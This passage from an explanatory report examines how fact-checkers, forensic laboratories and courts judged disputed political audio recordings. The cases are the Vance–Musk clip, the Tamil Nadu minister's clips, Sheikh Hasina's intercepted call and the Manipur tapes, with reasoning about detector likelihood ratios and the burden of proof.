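$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 256$$

But if the four were trained on the same data and make the same mistakes, the first flag guaranteed the other three, and the combined ratio is still 4.

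Real detectors fall somewhere between full independence, where the likelihood ratio is 256, and full dependence, where it is 4. Even a little dependence lowers the ratio sharply. Suppose that on 10% of recordings a shared feature, such as background noise, drives all four detectors to the same answer, and that on the rest they err independently. The chance that all four flag a synthetic clip is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.449, and the chance that all four flag a genuine one is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2⁴, or about 0.021. The ratio is about 21.

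| Share of recordings on which the four detectors answer as one | Likelihood ratio of four flags | Probability of a fake, from even odds | Probability of a fake, from a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 | 99.6% | 97% |
| 10% | 21 | 95% | 70% |
| 50% | 6 | 86% | 40% |
| 100% | 4 | 80% | 31% |

Occasional shared errors matter so much because four independent false alarms would occur on only about one genuine clip in 625. Almost any common cause of error will produce four false alarms together more often than that.

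The Buffalo platform's detectors overlapped in training data and design. In *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) list the five audio detectors it offered the year before the Vance clip. Three were trained on the same part of ASVspoof 2021, and two were built on RawNet2, which had done little better than guessing on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Ju and colleagues explain that a score reflects how closely a file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training set, and warn against treating it as a definite result.

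Less than two weeks before the Vance clip, Lead Stories checked another supposed leak, of Musk telling President Trump that Tesla was failing. Duke (2025), in *Audio Of Elon Musk Telling President Trump 'Tesla Is Going Down'*, reported that five tests on the Buffalo platform put the probability of AI at 97.8% to 100%, under the label "AI, No Doubt". Duke also noted that the clip's promoters offered no supporting evidence. The clip may well have been fake, but five related detectors on one platform cannot remove all doubt.

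Separate laboratories can use the same detection methods too. *GODDS* (Postiglione, Baldwin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Subrahmanian's group runs for journalists, which also has 20 audio detectors. The system draws on a method built on Whisper, a speech-recognition network, and the Buffalo platform used the same method. If Subrahmanian ran the Vance clip through GODDS, his test and Schenk's may have shared a detector.

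Counting Subrahmanian's result as 7 votes against 13 would also be wrong. In January 2024, phone calls using a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary, and some of the GODDS detectors rated even that known fake as possibly real. Postiglione and colleagues therefore plot each detector by how often its "fake" and "real" answers have proved correct, so that a human analyst can give more weight to the reliable ones. The analyst also considers what is known about the speaker and the event. An analyst could do better by running the whole set on recordings of known origin that resemble the disputed one and counting how often genuine clips produce the same pattern of scores. This method treats the 20 detectors as one instrument, so it doesn't require assuming that they are independent.

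The result of combining DW's scores depends heavily on which Hiya score is used. Under the generous assumptions that all the scores were independent and calibrated at even odds, and with the Buffalo platform counted as a single detector at 90%, the likelihood ratios would be 9 for Buffalo, 4.3 for Fraunhofer and 0.9 for Hiya, which multiply to about 34. Replacing DW's Hiya score with Schenk's raises the product to nearly 390. Both totals favour a fake, but neither outlet cited any test of these tools on noisy recordings that would justify the calculation.

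### From "likely" to "is"

The experts hedged, but much of that hedging was missing from the headlines and ratings based on their findings. Among the other outlets that covered the clip, Check Your Fact rated it "False" in Christine Sellers's *Did Vice President JD Vance Say Elon Musk Is 'Making Us Look Bad?'* (2025), which quotes Walter Scheirer, an AI expert at the University of Notre Dame. 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake* relied on the detection company Reality Defender. For *Viral Posts Share Phony 'Leaked' Audio of Vance Criticizing Musk* (2025), FactCheck.org asked GetReal Labs, a company that analyses manipulated media.

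| Outlet | What its expert or software concluded | What the outlet put in its headline or rating |
|---|---|---|
| DW | "likely inauthentic"; scores of 47% to 100% | "Likely fake" |
| PolitiFact (Abels) | Likely fabricated, "possibly" with AI | "False"; the headline advises scepticism |
| Lead Stories (Schenk) | "likely a deepfake" | "Is AI According To Detection Tools" |
| FactCheck.org | "likely inauthentic" | "Phony" |
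| 404 Media | "likely fake" | "Is Fake" |
| Check Your Fact (Sellers) | "likely AI-generated" | "False" |

Only DW kept the word "likely" in its verdict. How much uncertainty the others left out depends on what the experts meant by the word. On the American intelligence scale, a "likely" statement has at least a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The experts had not adopted that scale and may have been surer, but no outlet reported a number from any of them.

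The claim that the clip was inauthentic also became a claim that it was AI-generated. Farid's finding would fit a recording of a human impressionist too. DW nevertheless introduced his remark that the voice did not match Vance's by writing that early analyses suggested the audio was artificial. A poor match is hardly evidence of AI, since a good voice clone would match.

Outlets also drew on one another's findings. Sellers wrote that AI had generated the audio "according to Lead Stories". NewsGuard called the clip "an AI-generated fake", citing Lead Stories, the 100% score of one tool on the Buffalo platform, and its own test using Resemble AI software. Abels lists the Lead Stories article among her sources, as PolitiFact's method allows. The other three newsrooms had therefore at least read the Lead Stories article, though someone who read all four articles might think each newsroom had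 reached its conclusion separately.

FactCheck.org and DW also quote a single expert analysis under two names. On 24 March Emmanuelle Saliba of GetReal told FactCheck.org that the "cadence and intonation" were unlike Vance's and that the firm had not done a full biometric analysis. DW attributes the same sentences, almost word for word, to Farid, who had checked the clip with GetReal.

Sellers also cited a 99% score from Deepware, a scanner. The comparison by Ju and colleagues lists four video detectors for Deepware and none for audio. Unless Deepware had added one since 2024, the 99% score applied to the images that someone had laid over the sound.

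### What the other evidence was worth

All three fact-checkers also used evidence that came from no detector. Some of it was better than the scores.

The most useful evidence was how the clip surfaced. It appeared on a little-known TikTok account whose owner gave no place, date or source, although someone who had secretly recorded the vice-president insulting Musk could have taken the file to almost any newspaper. Scheirer called this the "most important" point. If, for example, one in ten genuine leaks and half of all fakes first appear this way, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favor of a fake. Nobody has measured those rates, and the obscure account and missing source should count as one piece of evidence because they usually occur together. Genuine leakers do hide their names, but they have less reason to hide where the recording was made.

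The first poster's identity was less certain than the articles suggest. Schenk and NewsGuard credited Joseiitalia (@josey6529 on TikTok). Abels found an older copy from another account, @valentinbeatz, and noted that both had posted videos critical of the Trump administration. An account hostile to the administration has a motive to fake a recording, but a leaker who shares its views might also send it a real one. If neither account made the clip, their politics have no bearing on whether it is genuine.

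The misspelling deserves little weight for the same reason. Schenk and DW both mention "Vence", and DW describes such mistakes as common in disinformation. But the misspelling is evidence about whoever typed the caption, and someone careless could make the same mistake when reposting a genuine recording. The hashtags, which included #italy, #mexico and #worldtok, suggest someone seeking views.

The poor sound could come from a forgery or a secret recording. Farid, Subrahmanian and Reality Defender all thought it suspicious, because forgers add noise to hide flaws and confuse detectors. But a phone hidden in a pocket also produces muffled audio. The noise also makes the words uncertain. Scheirer found the language nonsensical in places, citing a phrase he heard as "tank the economy in his cars". Schenk heard "and his cars", which makes sense. DW's reporters played one passage repeatedly and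 could not decide between "South Africa" and "South America", although the subtitles said "South Africa".

The denial is the weakest evidence, because Vance would probably have denied a genuine clip too. If an innocent politician denies such a recording 99% of the time and a guilty one 90%, a denial raises the probability that the clip is fake from 50% to only 52%. Politicians elsewhere have dismissed recordings that experts later judged genuine. Vance's warning that leaving the post up "could be defamation" might be slightly stronger evidence, since a lawsuit would expose him to questions under oath, but making the threat on X did not commit him to sue. Schenk nevertheless gave the spokesman's word the same prominence as the detectors' results in his opening answer. PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter* has a better rule, requiring reporters to verify what elected officials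 tell them independently rather than rely on it.

### Who has to prove what

Fact-checkers have written standards, but none sets a probability threshold for declaring a recording fake. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), sets 31 criteria for organisations that want its badge. Members must name their sources so that readers can repeat the work, check each key element against more than one named source where they can, set out evidence on both sides, and try to contact whoever made the claim. They must also apply the same standard to equivalent claims, whoever makes them. An outlet could meet every criterion whether it required 60% or 99% confidence before declaring a recording fake.

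PolitiFact's standard is closer to a legal rule. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) puts the burden of proof on the person making a statement, who "should be able to provide evidence" for it. A reporter proposes one of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and a panel of three editors decides by vote. The person who posted the Vance clip claimed it was leaked but offered no evidence, so the claim fails under the burden-of-proof rule, whatever the detectors found.

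No rating on PolitiFact's scale means "unproven". "False" is defined as "not accurate", which is a stronger claim than "the poster gave no evidence". In 2012 the Senate leader Harry Reid said a source had told him that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. PolitiFact rated this "Pants on Fire", its harshest rating, although Nieman Lab observed that nobody could know whether it was true until someone produced evidence.

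Other fact-checkers have a separate category for unproven claims. Snopes uses *Unproven* when the evidence is "inconclusive or self-contradictory", and Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check* has used "Unfounded" for statements with insufficient evidence. Some writers use the phrase "no evidence" to similar effect, but it needs care. The Daily Dot ended its article by saying there was no evidence that the audio was anything more than a fabrication, which makes fabrication the default. With the same lack of evidence, the Daily Kos writer treated the audio as authentic by default.

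PolitiFact's rule is defensible. The person who posts a leak is best placed to say where it came from, and if fact-checkers had to disprove every anonymous clip, forgers could produce clips faster than anyone could test them. Readers may also take "unproven" to mean "perhaps true", which rewards the forger. But Vance also made a factual claim, that AI had generated the clip, and he offered no evidence either. If fact-checkers apply one standard to equivalent claims, as the international code requires, his claim needs evidence beyond his own word.

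The claims "the leak is unsupported" and "the audio is AI-made" need different proof. An editor can establish the first claim almost completely by reading the posts, searching for an original and asking the poster. It remains true even if the recording is equally likely to be real or fake, but it can quickly become false if somebody produces the original. The second claim requires evidence that a machine produced the speech, and that evidence must be strong enough to justify calling a possible leaker a forger.

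The claim that the speaker is not Vance falls between the two, and it is always at least as safe as the claim about AI. Suppose an editor is 95% sure the voice is not his and thinks 85% of such impersonations now come from voice-cloning software. The probability that this one did is 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. An editor who requires 90% before making an accusation can write that the voice is not Vance's but cannot yet write that AI made it. Subrahmanian made the same distinction when he called the clip likely fabricated and only possibly AI-generated. A verdict that kept to the evidence would have been roughly that the posts give no source for the recording, that the voice is probably not the vice-president's, and that software may have generated it.

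## When the speaker says the recording is fake: Tamil Nadu 2023 and Bangladesh 2025

JD Vance's denial agreed with most of the scores that detection software gave the clip. A denial is harder to deal with when examiners contradict it, as they did in 2023 over a recording of a state minister in India and in 2025 over a recorded phone call by Sheikh Hasina, the former prime minister of Bangladesh. The minister risked embarrassment, but Hasina was on trial for crimes against humanity, and the judges who sentenced her to death relied partly on the call.

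### Two clips from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, who led the Tamil Nadu branch of India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), released a noisy 26-second recording in which a voice like that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then the state's finance minister, accused members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiaga Rajan called the clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated", and wrote on Twitter, "NEVER trust an Audio clip without an attributable source." On 25 April, Annamalai released a second, much clearer clip of 56 seconds, in which the voice disparaged the minister's party and praised the BJP. Thiaga Rajan rejected that one too.

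For its 2023 article *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, Rest of World sent both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights nonprofit WITNESS runs to connect journalists with forensic specialists. Three teams examined the clips separately: the detection companies DeepMedia and Reality Defender, and six researchers at the University of Naples Federico II led by Luisa Verdoliva.

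| Team | Noisy 26-second clip | Clear 56-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Inconclusive, though the voice "sounds as though it may be AI-generated" | Authentic; its detector gave 87% confidence |
| University of Naples | Authentic at first, then further from the minister's voice, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

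The Naples team collected 50 minutes of clean speech from three of the minister's speeches on YouTube and measured the distance between that speech and the voice in each clip. A passage counted as authentic if the distance stayed below a threshold. The clear clip stayed below it throughout. In the noisy clip, the distance grew after the opening, which could mean that the speaker was someone else, that the voice was synthetic, or only that poor audio quality made the recording less similar to the clean speech.

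Reality Defender based its verdict on the noisy clip partly on missing words, "as if the voice converter failed to grasp the right pronunciations". The team added that the words might have been removed deliberately to make the clip seem real. But noise also obscures words in real recordings, so missing words are weak evidence of a fake unless someone has measured how often they occur in real and fake recordings.

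DeepMedia's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, gave a reason for the company's verdict on the clear clip that anyone could follow. He said that no text-to-speech system of the time could easily produce English with that southern Indian accent at that quality. That was a sound argument in 2023, but an examiner using it now would first have to test current generators on the accent. The 87% is a detector score. If DeepMedia had calibrated it at even odds on similar recordings, it would correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 6.7 in favour of a genuine clip.

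Three teams using different methods agreed on the clear clip, which is better support than several detectors on one platform would give. The noisy clip should be reported as inconclusive, because two of the three teams would not call it fake and noise could have produced the features that persuaded the third. DeepMedia and the Naples team both named noise as the obstacle. Nobody had an original file, and neither politician's office answered Rest of World's questions. Annamalai was the obvious person to ask because he had released both clips.

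Thiaga Rajan had said both clips were fabricated. If the three teams were right about the clear one, that denial was false, so his denial of the noisy one deserves little weight. A genuine clear clip would also make the noisy one somewhat more likely to be genuine, because it suggests that someone was secretly recording the minister. The noisy clip could still be fake, because someone with a genuine recording could release it to make a fake more believable.

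WITNESS did not choose the verdict, because the teams in its force pass on their analysis and leave journalists to decide what to publish. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, the force had about 40 experts in 15 teams. In a pilot year, they looked at dozens of suspicious clips and investigated six high-impact cases in depth, four of them involving audio. They work mostly with local reporters who cannot get forensic help otherwise. The project's manager, Shirin Anlen, said that no tool they had tried had both passed their tests and given transparent, accessible results. The force sometimes defends genuine recordings. In May 2023, amid rumours that the Sudanese commander Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo was dead, social media users suspected that a new audio message from him was AI-generated. An analysis that WITNESS arranged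 found it very likely authentic.

### The Hasina call

Hasina resigned and fled to India on 5 August 2024 after weeks of protests in which up to 1,400 people died, according to United Nations investigators. In March 2025 someone leaked a recording of a call she had made on 18 July 2024 to Fazle Noor Taposh, her nephew and then a mayor in Dhaka. The National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre, a state interception agency, had recorded it. In the call she says she has told the security forces to use lethal weapons and to shoot wherever they find their targets.

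For BBC's *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests*, published in July 2025, reporters gave the leaked file to Earshot, a group of audio investigators. Audio examiners check such a file in several ways. The BBC reported what Earshot found on each of the following except room acoustics:

1. **Telephone band.** A conventional phone call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz (cycles per second). If the voices on a spectrogram stop at those limits while other sounds go beyond them, the other sounds came from somewhere else. Earshot found telephone frequencies together with background sounds, and concluded that someone had probably played the call on a speaker in a room and recorded it there.
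2. **Room acoustics.** Sound from a speaker reaches a microphone directly and again after bouncing off the walls. The echo should fade in the same way from beginning to end, and it should be the same for both voices, because both came out of one speaker. A passage inserted from elsewhere would usually bring a different echo with it.
3. **Mains hum.** The electricity supply in Bangladesh alternates at 50 hertz, and a recorder near mains-powered equipment often picks up a faint hum at that frequency or its multiples. An examiner filters out everything else and follows the hum through the recording. It drifts smoothly as demand on the grid changes, but a cut can make the wave jump. If someone has kept a log of the grid's frequency, the drift can also date the recording. Earshot found the hum throughout and took it as a sign that nobody had manipulated the audio. The BBC's account mentions no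 comparison with a log.
4. **Noise floor.** This is the background noise that remains when nobody is speaking. Joining two recordings often makes it step up or down. Earshot found it consistent.
5. **Breath, rhythm and intonation.** Speakers pause for air, hurry and hesitate, and their pitch tends to fall over a phrase. Synthetic speech can get these wrong. Earshot found no signs of synthesis in them.

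Earshot reported no evidence of editing and called it "highly unlikely" that a machine had generated the speech.

These steps support the two findings unequally. If Earshot was right that someone had recorded the call off a speaker, any room echo and the noise floor come largely from that second recording. So does any hum at 50 hertz, which is too low to pass through an ordinary phone call. An unbroken hum is good evidence that nobody cut the file after the playback. It is much weaker evidence about the file that was played, because a spliced or cloned call would have picked up the same hum. Earshot therefore depended mainly on breath, rhythm and intonation to judge whether a machine made the speech.

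The best evidence that the voice was not cloned came from outside the audio. For *‘Shoot directly’* (2025), The Daily Star obtained documents showing that the call took place on 18 July and that the receiving number belonged to the Prime Minister's Office. Hasina had used that number since at least 2019. Official telephone directories confirmed the mayor's number. A forger would have needed to know about a real call between the two that day, or to fake the records as well.

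The Daily Star also had the audio examined by Tech Global Institute, a technology nonprofit, which found alteration highly unlikely and identified the speakers as "most likely" Hasina and Taposh. Al Jazeera's *‘Shoot them’* (2025) reported checks for AI manipulation and a voice match on its own set of calls. The BBC, Daily Star and Al Jazeera reports were probably not three independent confirmations. Tanvir Hassan Zoha, an investigator and prosecutor in the case, told Haq (2025), in *How Digital Evidence Proved the July Uprising War-Crimes Case*, that the BBC and Al Jazeera had consulted Earshot and Tech Global, so two laboratories may account for all three reports.

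### Fabricated, doctored or out of context

Hasina's party, the Awami League, gave several answers about the recording. A spokesperson told the BBC that the party could not confirm whether the recording was authentic, and denied that it showed any "unlawful intention". A joint general secretary, AFM Bahauddin Nasim, told The Daily Star that it was "fabricated and AI-generated". The party told Al Jazeera that it was "cherry-picked, doctored or both".

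Hasina herself disputed what the audio meant. Before the verdict she told the news agency AFP that it had been "taken out of context", according to Asia News Network's *Ousted Bangladeshi prime minister Sheikh Hasina refuses to apologise*. She also called the audio files "fragmentary" in the Awami League's *Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina Comments on the International Crimes Tribunal*. Her son, Sajeeb Wazed Joy, said the order had covered only violent, armed protesters.

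Saying that a call was taken out of context implies that the call was real, and someone whose voice had been cloned would have little reason to argue about whom the order covered. These later answers are therefore moderate evidence that the words were hers. They are stronger evidence than a denial would be of the opposite, because they run against the speaker's interest. The complaint that the files are fragmentary concerns editing instead. A tamper examination can look for a join inside a recording, but it cannot recover what the speakers said before the recording starts or after it ends.

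The argument about context had some force, and an acoustic examination could not have settled it. The journalist David Bergman went through the whole conversation in *Was Joy right to claim that Hasina did not instruct lethal force*, published in Prothom Alo. Before Hasina mentions the order, she and Taposh discuss arson and attacks on buildings, and afterwards she says she had held back until then out of concern for the students. Bergman thinks that, judging by the call alone, the order could reasonably refer to the attackers. He concludes otherwise because the police chief testified that the home minister phoned him that day with Hasina's instruction to use lethal weapons against the movement, and because the death toll rose from over 50 on 18 July to nearly 200 the next day.

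### What the tribunal relied on

Bangladesh's International Crimes Tribunal, a domestic court, tried Hasina in absentia. In September 2025 the prosecution played four of her calls. Zoha testified that he had seized the recordings from the interception agency and that police experts had matched the voices, according to The Daily Star's *‘Rab helicopters will strike from above’* (2025). Investigators had taken 69 audio clips and three sets of call records from the agency in December 2024, before the leak. Amir Hossain, Hasina's state-appointed lawyer, suggested to Zoha that AI had generated the recordings, but Zoha said they were genuine.

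The tribunal convicted Sheikh Hasina on 17 November 2025. According to Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina ordered use of drones, helicopter, lethal weapons to kill*, the tribunal accepted the audio because the police forensic laboratory had found the conversations genuine and not AI-generated, and because the judges had listened to them in court and also thought them authentic.

The judges should have given almost no weight to what they heard, because participants in the Florida State University experiment, who included judges, classified audio no better than chance. The police laboratory's finding deserves more weight, but how much depends on an error rate that press accounts of the verdict do not give. The Czech experiment showed that a voice match cannot rule out a clone.

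How the files reached the court was stronger evidence, though it also had a weakness. Zoha told Haq that his team computed hash values for the data it seized. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. It can show that nobody altered a file after the seizure, but not whether anyone altered it before. By then the interception agency had passed to a government hostile to Hasina, and Zoha was investigator, witness and prosecutor at once. An independent laboratory could have compared the agency's copy with the leaked one, which had apparently passed through a loudspeaker. Neither the BBC nor The Daily Star reports such a comparison.

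Bergman complained in Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina trial* that Hossain, the defence lawyer, claimed the calls were AI creations without arranging any independent tests. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2025) notes that Hossain had no instructions from his clients and called no witnesses, while the prosecution called 54. The organisation concluded that the trial fell short of international standards.

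The claim of fakery may even have drawn attention away from a better defence. The judges also relied on a 14 July call in which they found Hasina said she had "already ordered" the hanging of students. In Prothom Alo's *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*, Bergman points out that the judgment's own transcript translates the same Bangla phrase as "I have told you". The judges did not explain the difference. A competent lawyer could have contested the translation without forensic equipment.

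A year after the verdict, the prosecution was still waiting for an appeal hearing, according to *শেখ হাসিনার মৃত্যুদণ্ডের রায়ের এক বছর, আপিল শুনানির অপেক্ষায় রাষ্ট্রপক্ষ* (2026), a report by the news site bdnews24.

### Physical traces and detector scores

Earshot's kind of evidence can support "genuine" more strongly than a detector can. The best system in the SAFE challenge missed so many laundered clips, including ones replayed through a loudspeaker, that a clean result was only about 1.5 times as probable for a genuine recording as for a laundered fake. A continuous mains hum can be stronger evidence because a voice generator would not be expected to produce one, so someone would have to add it to a fake.

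How strongly the hum suggests that a recording is genuine depends on how many forgers play their clones in a room and record them. Suppose that 80% of genuine calls recorded off a speaker have a continuous hum, but only 2% of clones straight out of the software do. A clone re-recorded in a room would have an 80% chance of a hum, the same as a genuine call.

| Share of forgers who play the clone in a room and record it | Likelihood ratio of a continuous hum, for genuine |
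|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 25% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

Nobody knows what share of fakes are re-recorded. Forgers have a reason to do it, since it hides flaws from detectors and requires only a speaker and a second phone. Re-recording also adds an echo, background sounds and a steady noise floor, so an examiner who multiplies the evidence of all four traces wrongly treats them as independent. The other signs are no harder to fake. A filter can limit a clone to the telephone band in seconds, or the forger can play it down a real phone line. Voice conversion keeps much of a human actor's timing and can keep the breathing too.

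Some traces, such as electrical hum, are much harder to forge. If the hum in an original recording matches the grid's logged frequency for the evening of 18 July 2024, a forger would have needed that log and the skill to create a matching hum. If the hum was picked up during a later playback, a match only dates the playback. Investigators therefore learn far more from the original recording than from a copy, however carefully they examine the copy.

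### Should acoustic examination outrank software?

There is a fair case for giving a detector's percentage less weight than an acoustic examination. An examiner can point to the second at which the hum jumps, and an opposing expert can open the same file and check. A detector gives a number whose basis neither side can examine, and its training data may have included nothing like the disputed call. The examiner can also notice that a file is a recording of a playback and work out which traces are still useful as evidence.

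But a conclusion can be wrong even when an opponent can check the reasoning behind it. Voiceprint examiners could also show a jury their charts. In the Czech experiment, two examiners judged the same recordings by ear and erred in opposite directions. Detectors at least have published error rates, even if the test recordings differ from those in the case. Earshot gave no rate with its "highly unlikely", so a reader cannot tell whether it means one chance in 20 or one in 1,000.

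Measuring the examiners' error rate would not be difficult. Someone could record 50 genuine calls off a speaker, play 50 clones through the same speaker, shuffle them and ask the examiners which are which. If the examiners accepted none of the clones, their true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, so even a perfect result would support a likelihood ratio of no more than about 17 for "genuine". That is still much stronger evidence than a clean result from the best SAFE system. Acoustic examination is the more informative method in principle, but nobody will know by how much until someone runs such a test.

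### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term "liar's dividend", expected the dividend to grow as the public learned how easily recordings can be faked. Gupta, whose company had tested the Tamil Nadu clips, told Rest of World that "everyone has plausible deniability". Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, said Myanmar's army had challenged real evidence of human rights violations as fake.

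*The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments that measured the dividend among more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician from either a text report or a video. Some then saw the politician falsely claim that the story was misinformation, either by stressing that nobody can tell what is true any more or by rallying supporters against the opponents behind the story. Others saw an apology or no reply. All of them then said how much they supported the politician.

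When the report was in text, the false claims raised support for the politician among members of both parties, and they worked better than silence or an apology. They had little effect when the report included video. People seem to trust what they can watch a politician do. The claims did not noticeably lower trust in the media generally.

The experiments tested text and video but not audio, which lies somewhere between them. A listener hears the politician's voice but sees no face or setting, and many people encounter a leaked call only as quotations in a news story, where the result for text may apply. The finding about video may not last, since the experiments predate the generators of 2026. The experiments also do not show that a denial survives a forensic report, because participants did not see one, whereas Thiaga Rajan's denial of the clear clip had to compete with three.

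### Who should have to prove it

Nasim told The Daily Star that nobody could treat the audio as authentic until Hasina and Taposh acknowledged it. That rule would let speakers veto any recording of themselves. Thiaga Rajan's rule, never to trust a clip without an attributable source, is more reasonable, but it would exclude most whistleblowers' recordings as well as forgeries.

The burden should begin with whoever publishes the recording, as it does under PolitiFact's rule. Annamalai did not meet it when he released clips without a source. The BBC and The Daily Star came much closer, with an examination, a date, the agency that made the recording and, in The Daily Star's case, telephone records. After a publisher has provided that much evidence, an unsupported claim that the recording is AI should not return the burden to the publisher. The speaker has evidence that nobody else has, such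 as a phone, a diary and hours of comparison speech, and can offer some of it for testing.

This arrangement is harder on people who publish evidence against the powerful. GIJN warns that journalists now have to prove that even a properly sourced recording is real. A villager who films soldiers has no laboratory to test the footage, and a record of when, where and on what device it was made may be the only proof the villager can offer. That is a reason to accept good provenance without also demanding a forensic report.

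A criminal court has less freedom to shift the burden, because the prosecution must prove its case and the accused may say nothing. Judges can still require the defence to give some reason for doubting a recording before the court examines the question, and a draft American rule of evidence divides the duties similarly. This requirement is fair only if the accused can get the recording tested. In January 2026, two of Hasina's former colleagues, Anisul Huq and Salman F Rahman, asked the tribunal that had convicted her for foreign experts to compare the voices on a call. The judges refused, saying there was no scope for such testing at that stage, according to The Business Standard's *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*. A court that dismisses a claim of fakery because the defence has no evidence should not also prevent the defence from getting it. Where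 the accused cannot pay for an examination, the court can order one itself, as India's Supreme Court did with disputed recordings from the state of Manipur.

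## The Manipur tapes: forensic laboratories disagree before India's Supreme Court

India's Supreme Court has been trying since 2024 to find out whether N. Biren Singh, the former chief minister of Manipur, is the man speaking on a secret recording. A private laboratory put the probability at 93%. Two government laboratories then submitted four reports, none of which gave a clear opinion on the voice. The laboratories examined different files and mostly answered different questions, though lawyers on both sides have argued as if the laboratories disagreed about whether the recording is genuine.

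In May 2023, violence broke out in Manipur, a state in India's northeast, between the Meitei community of the Imphal valley and the Kuki communities of the surrounding hills. It followed a march protesting a court order on the Meiteis' demand for Scheduled Tribe status. More than 260 people have died, according to The Hitavada's *SC orders forensic test of audio clip linking ex-CM to Manipur violence* (2026). Singh, a Meitei politician from the BJP, resigned in February 2025.

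Transcripts of the recording appeared in August 2024. According to Maktoob Media's *Kuki rights group*, the speaker says that India's home minister, Amit Shah, told him to stop using bombs, and that he then told his men to keep using them secretly. He also says he shielded militants who had stolen weapons from police armouries. The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust asked the Supreme Court for a court-monitored investigation, alleging that Singh had organised attacks on Kukis. The state government, which Singh then led, called the clips "fake", according to Outlook India's *Supreme Court*.

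### What each laboratory received

On 8 November 2024, in *Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India & Anr*, the Supreme Court of India gave the trust a chance to file material indicating that the clip was authentic before the judges considered it. Six days later the trust gave Truth Labs, a private forensic firm in Hyderabad, one pen drive with the 48-minute, 46-second recording and another with speeches by Singh. On 18 January 2025, after tests by ear, spectrogram and statistics, Truth Labs concluded that the voices matched with 93% probability, according to LiveLaw's *Manipur Police Sent Edited Clips For Forensic Analysis* (2025). The firm also found the recording unedited, as Newsreel Asia's *Govt Forensic Lab Claims ‘Manipur Tapes’ Tampered With* reports.

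The Central Forensic Science Laboratory in Guwahati, in neighbouring Assam, was also examining audio for the state authorities. The judges were dissatisfied with its report, which reached the court in May 2025. On 19 August they complained of "wishy-washy answers" and said they had asked the laboratory only to compare two voices, not to authenticate the clips, according to The Wire (2025). A lawyer for Manipur said he could not follow the conversation, which suggests the sound was poor.

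On 25 August the Supreme Court of India noted that the Guwahati laboratory had made no clear finding on the voice and sent the matter to what is now the National Forensic Sciences University in Gandhinagar, Gujarat. It asked the university whether anyone had "modified, edited or tampered with" the clips, and whether the voices matched, "so as to give a clear finding that it is the same person". That wording mentions only one of the possible answers. A neutral request would have asked for a likelihood ratio.

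The university reported in October 2025, and the judges read parts of its report aloud on 3 November. The university found that four exhibits showed signs of tampering, were not the original source recording and were not fit for voice comparison. It therefore offered no opinion on "similarity and dissimilarity of the speakers" (Thomas, 2025, *‘Audio clips linked to ex-Manipur CM tampered’*).

The trust replied that the Manipur police had sent the university only four clips. They lasted 0:30, 1:28, 0:36 and 1:47, a total of 4 minutes and 21 seconds, or about 9% of the recording. The judges said in December that they were a "little disturbed" by this. On 7 January 2026 the Supreme Court of India ordered the authorities to send the entire 48-minute recording, with the same two questions.

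On 30 March 2026 the university reported that the longer clip had been edited too, and again could not say whether the voice was Singh's. According to Yadav, in *Manipur violence*, the trust's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, said at the next hearing that one of several Meitei leaders who met Singh had recorded the conversation on his phone, then cut it from 54 minutes to 48 to remove his own voice. The judges asked whether he would hand over the full version.

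On 30 April Bhushan offered a recording of 2 hours and 26 minutes. The university wanted the first copy taken from the phone, because later copies can lose quality and it needed an unaltered file to compute a hash. Bhushan said the whistleblower had deleted the original from his phone out of fear (Bakshi, 2026, *Manipur Violence : Supreme Court Asks Whistleblower To Give First Generation Copy*). The Supreme Court of India ordered the trust to supply the pen drive holding the first copy.

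The university's six-page report on that copy is dated 30 July 2026. Aishwarya Bhati, a senior government lawyer, told the court on 7 August that even the first copy had alterations and that nobody could reliably verify it. NDTV's *Forensic Report Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated* (2026) reports that she put the number of alterations at 41, citing a scientist at a central laboratory.

| Report | Material examined | Finding on editing | Finding on the voice |
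|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Labs, January 2025 | About 48 minutes | Unedited | 93% probability of a match |
| Guwahati, by May 2025 | Not the full recording, according to the trust | Not public | No clear finding |
| Gandhinagar, October 2025 | Four clips, 4:21 in all | Altered | No opinion |
| Gandhinagar, March 2026 | About 48 minutes | Edited | Unable to compare |
| Gandhinagar, July 2026 | 2 hours 26 minutes | Altered | Unable to compare |

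At the August hearing, the latest that the Indian press has reported, the judges gave both sides the July report, ordered them to keep it confidential and adjourned. As far as public reports show, the court had neither ordered an investigation nor dismissed the petition as of early December 2026.

### Altered and fabricated

Cutting 30 seconds out of a longer recording creates an edited file that is not the original. The October finding would have been true of the four police clips even if Singh had spoken every word on them, so it could not show that anyone had invented his words.

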